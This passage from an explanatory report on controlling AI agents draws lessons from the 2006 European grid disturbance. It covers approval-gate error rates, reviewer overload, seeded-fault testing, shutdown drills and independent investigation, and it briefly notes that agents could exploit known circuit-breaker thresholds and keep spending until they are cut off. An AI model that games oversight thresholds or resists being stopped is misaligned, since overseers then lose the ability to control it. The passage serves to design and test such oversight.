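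- Several organizations share a set of rules. They can agree on joint tests, automatic limits on shared resources, and a waiting period before a transaction becomes final.
- Agents meet on the open internet under no common authority. No single operator can stop a failure that spreads between systems, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for trying.

One recommendation for shared resources is to hide the thresholds that trigger a circuit breaker so that agents can't exploit them. But secrecy is also risky. For example, E.ON Netz's dispatchers ran a line close to a limit they didn't know. A reasonable compromise would be to share the thresholds among the organizations' checkers but not with the agents.

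The proposals are mostly compatible. A company that owns all its agents would probably benefit first from identifiers, a way to undo actions and circuit breakers that act in stages. Market rules become more useful when agents belong to different owners. All three works propose frameworks without testing them, so they provide no evidence of how well the measures would combine.

### Judging a gate by its errors

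Suppose a company's agents propose 10,000 actions a day, and 1 percent of them are unsafe. Its gate has an unsafe-approval rate of 3 percent and a false-rejection rate of 22 percent, about the rates Xia measured for the gate with independent evidence.

| | Unsafe actions | Safe actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Approved | 3 | 7,722 | 7,725 |
| Blocked | 97 | 2,178 | 2,275 |

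Only about one in 23 blocked actions is unsafe. Reviewing every blocked action at two minutes each would take 76 hours a day, or about ten full-time reviewers. Reid and colleagues warn that people who face too many approval requests start approving them by reflex. They recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

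A second gate might approve 10 percent of unsafe actions but reject only 1 percent of safe ones. It would let 10 unsafe actions through each day and block 99 safe ones. To compare the two gates, let u be the unsafe-approval rate, r the false-rejection rate, U the average harm from an unsafe action and R the average harm from blocking a safe one. The expected harm per day is

100uU + 9,900rR

The first gate stops seven more unsafe actions but blocks 2,079 more safe ones. It is better only if an unsafe action does more than 297 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked safe one. That could be true of large payments but probably isn't true of changes to a draft document. The company should therefore measure error rates separately for different kinds of action.

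The figure of 2,178 blocked safe actions is almost certainly too high for ordinary work, because Xia chose requests that would bring the voltage close to its limit. Suppose only 5 percent of the company's safe actions are that close to a limit, and the gate blocks 22 percent of those and 0.5 percent of the rest. The gate would then block about 156 safe actions a day, a false-rejection rate of 1.6 percent.

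The unsafe-approval rate could be higher or lower in ordinary work than in the test, because some unsafe actions may be obvious and others may involve errors the test never included. Before relying on either rate, the company should have people carefully label a random sample of its own agents' actions.

Random samples, however, find missed dangers slowly. With three unsafe actions among 7,725 approved ones, someone who checked 100 approvals a day would find one about every 26 days. The company can learn faster by seeding faults, which means adding actions it knows are unsafe. If the gate blocks all 100 representative seeded actions, the company can be about 95 percent confident that the gate would approve fewer than 3 percent of such actions. The seeded actions need to resemble the dangers the company faces, and they must not take effect if the gate approves them.

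### Drills, seeded faults and near misses

People who review blocked actions need the same kind of test. Reid and colleagues suggest mixing known errors and replays of near misses into reviewers' normal work. For real cases, someone first establishes the right answer with ample time and information, and the company then compares it with what reviewers decide under their usual workload. Reid and colleagues also recommend injecting faults such as missing agents, delayed responses and contradictory tool results, to see whether the whole system stops the problem from spreading or makes it worse.

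A drill tests the response after a check has failed. UCTE found that dispatchers didn't always train for disturbances that began outside their grids, and that joint simulator training with neighbors was uncommon. A drill on a case like Landesbergen could have tested whether staff at both companies used the same limit for the line and simulated a remedy before applying it.

A company could run a drill by switching off its checker at a quiet time, or by ordering staff to stop a harmless test agent. It should measure how long the agent keeps its access. In the earlier purchasing example, the company needed ten minutes to cut off the agent, which could spend $50,000 in that time. If a drill showed that the company needed an hour, the possible loss would be $300,000, and it would have to lower the spending limit or respond faster.

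Near misses can reveal problems that no one thought to test. E.ON Netz had switched off the Ems line several times in previous years to let ships pass, and once operators had redispatched power plants because the lines around Landesbergen were heavily loaded. A report on that case could have led to a rule requiring an N-1 calculation before anyone switched off the line. For agents, a near miss might be an unsafe action that the gate approved but that failed because a server happened to be down.

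Companies have little reason to publish such cases. Reid and colleagues note that public databases mostly record AI failures that have already become public, while those that companies find internally stay private. They suggest that organizations whose agents share an environment should require one another to report incidents.

### Independent investigation

The people closest to a failure may explain it too narrowly. In a report presented 11 days after the disturbance, E.ON blamed mainly "errors of human assessment" and ruled out a technical fault, according to Agence Europe's *E.ON seeks to clear itself by attributing blackout on 4 November* (2006). UCTE also found poor judgment, but it identified three other problems that replacing the dispatchers would not have corrected: the missing automatic test, the late notice to neighbors and the different protection settings.

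UCTE wasn't fully independent either. Its committee consisted of grid operators' representatives, with a chairman from TenneT, and it relied on information from the companies without auditing them. The European energy regulators' group, ERGEG, formed its own working group three days after the disturbance. According to the announcement of its final report, ERGEG's *Blackout of 4 November 2006* (2007), the group also considered lessons from earlier events.

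The checker should save each proposal, its estimate of the system's state at the time, the limits it applied and its decision, because outside investigators of an agent failure would need more than the agents' logs. UCTE's investigators could calculate what E.ON Netz had missed because they had access to saved data on the whole European grid from 9:30 and 10:00 that evening.
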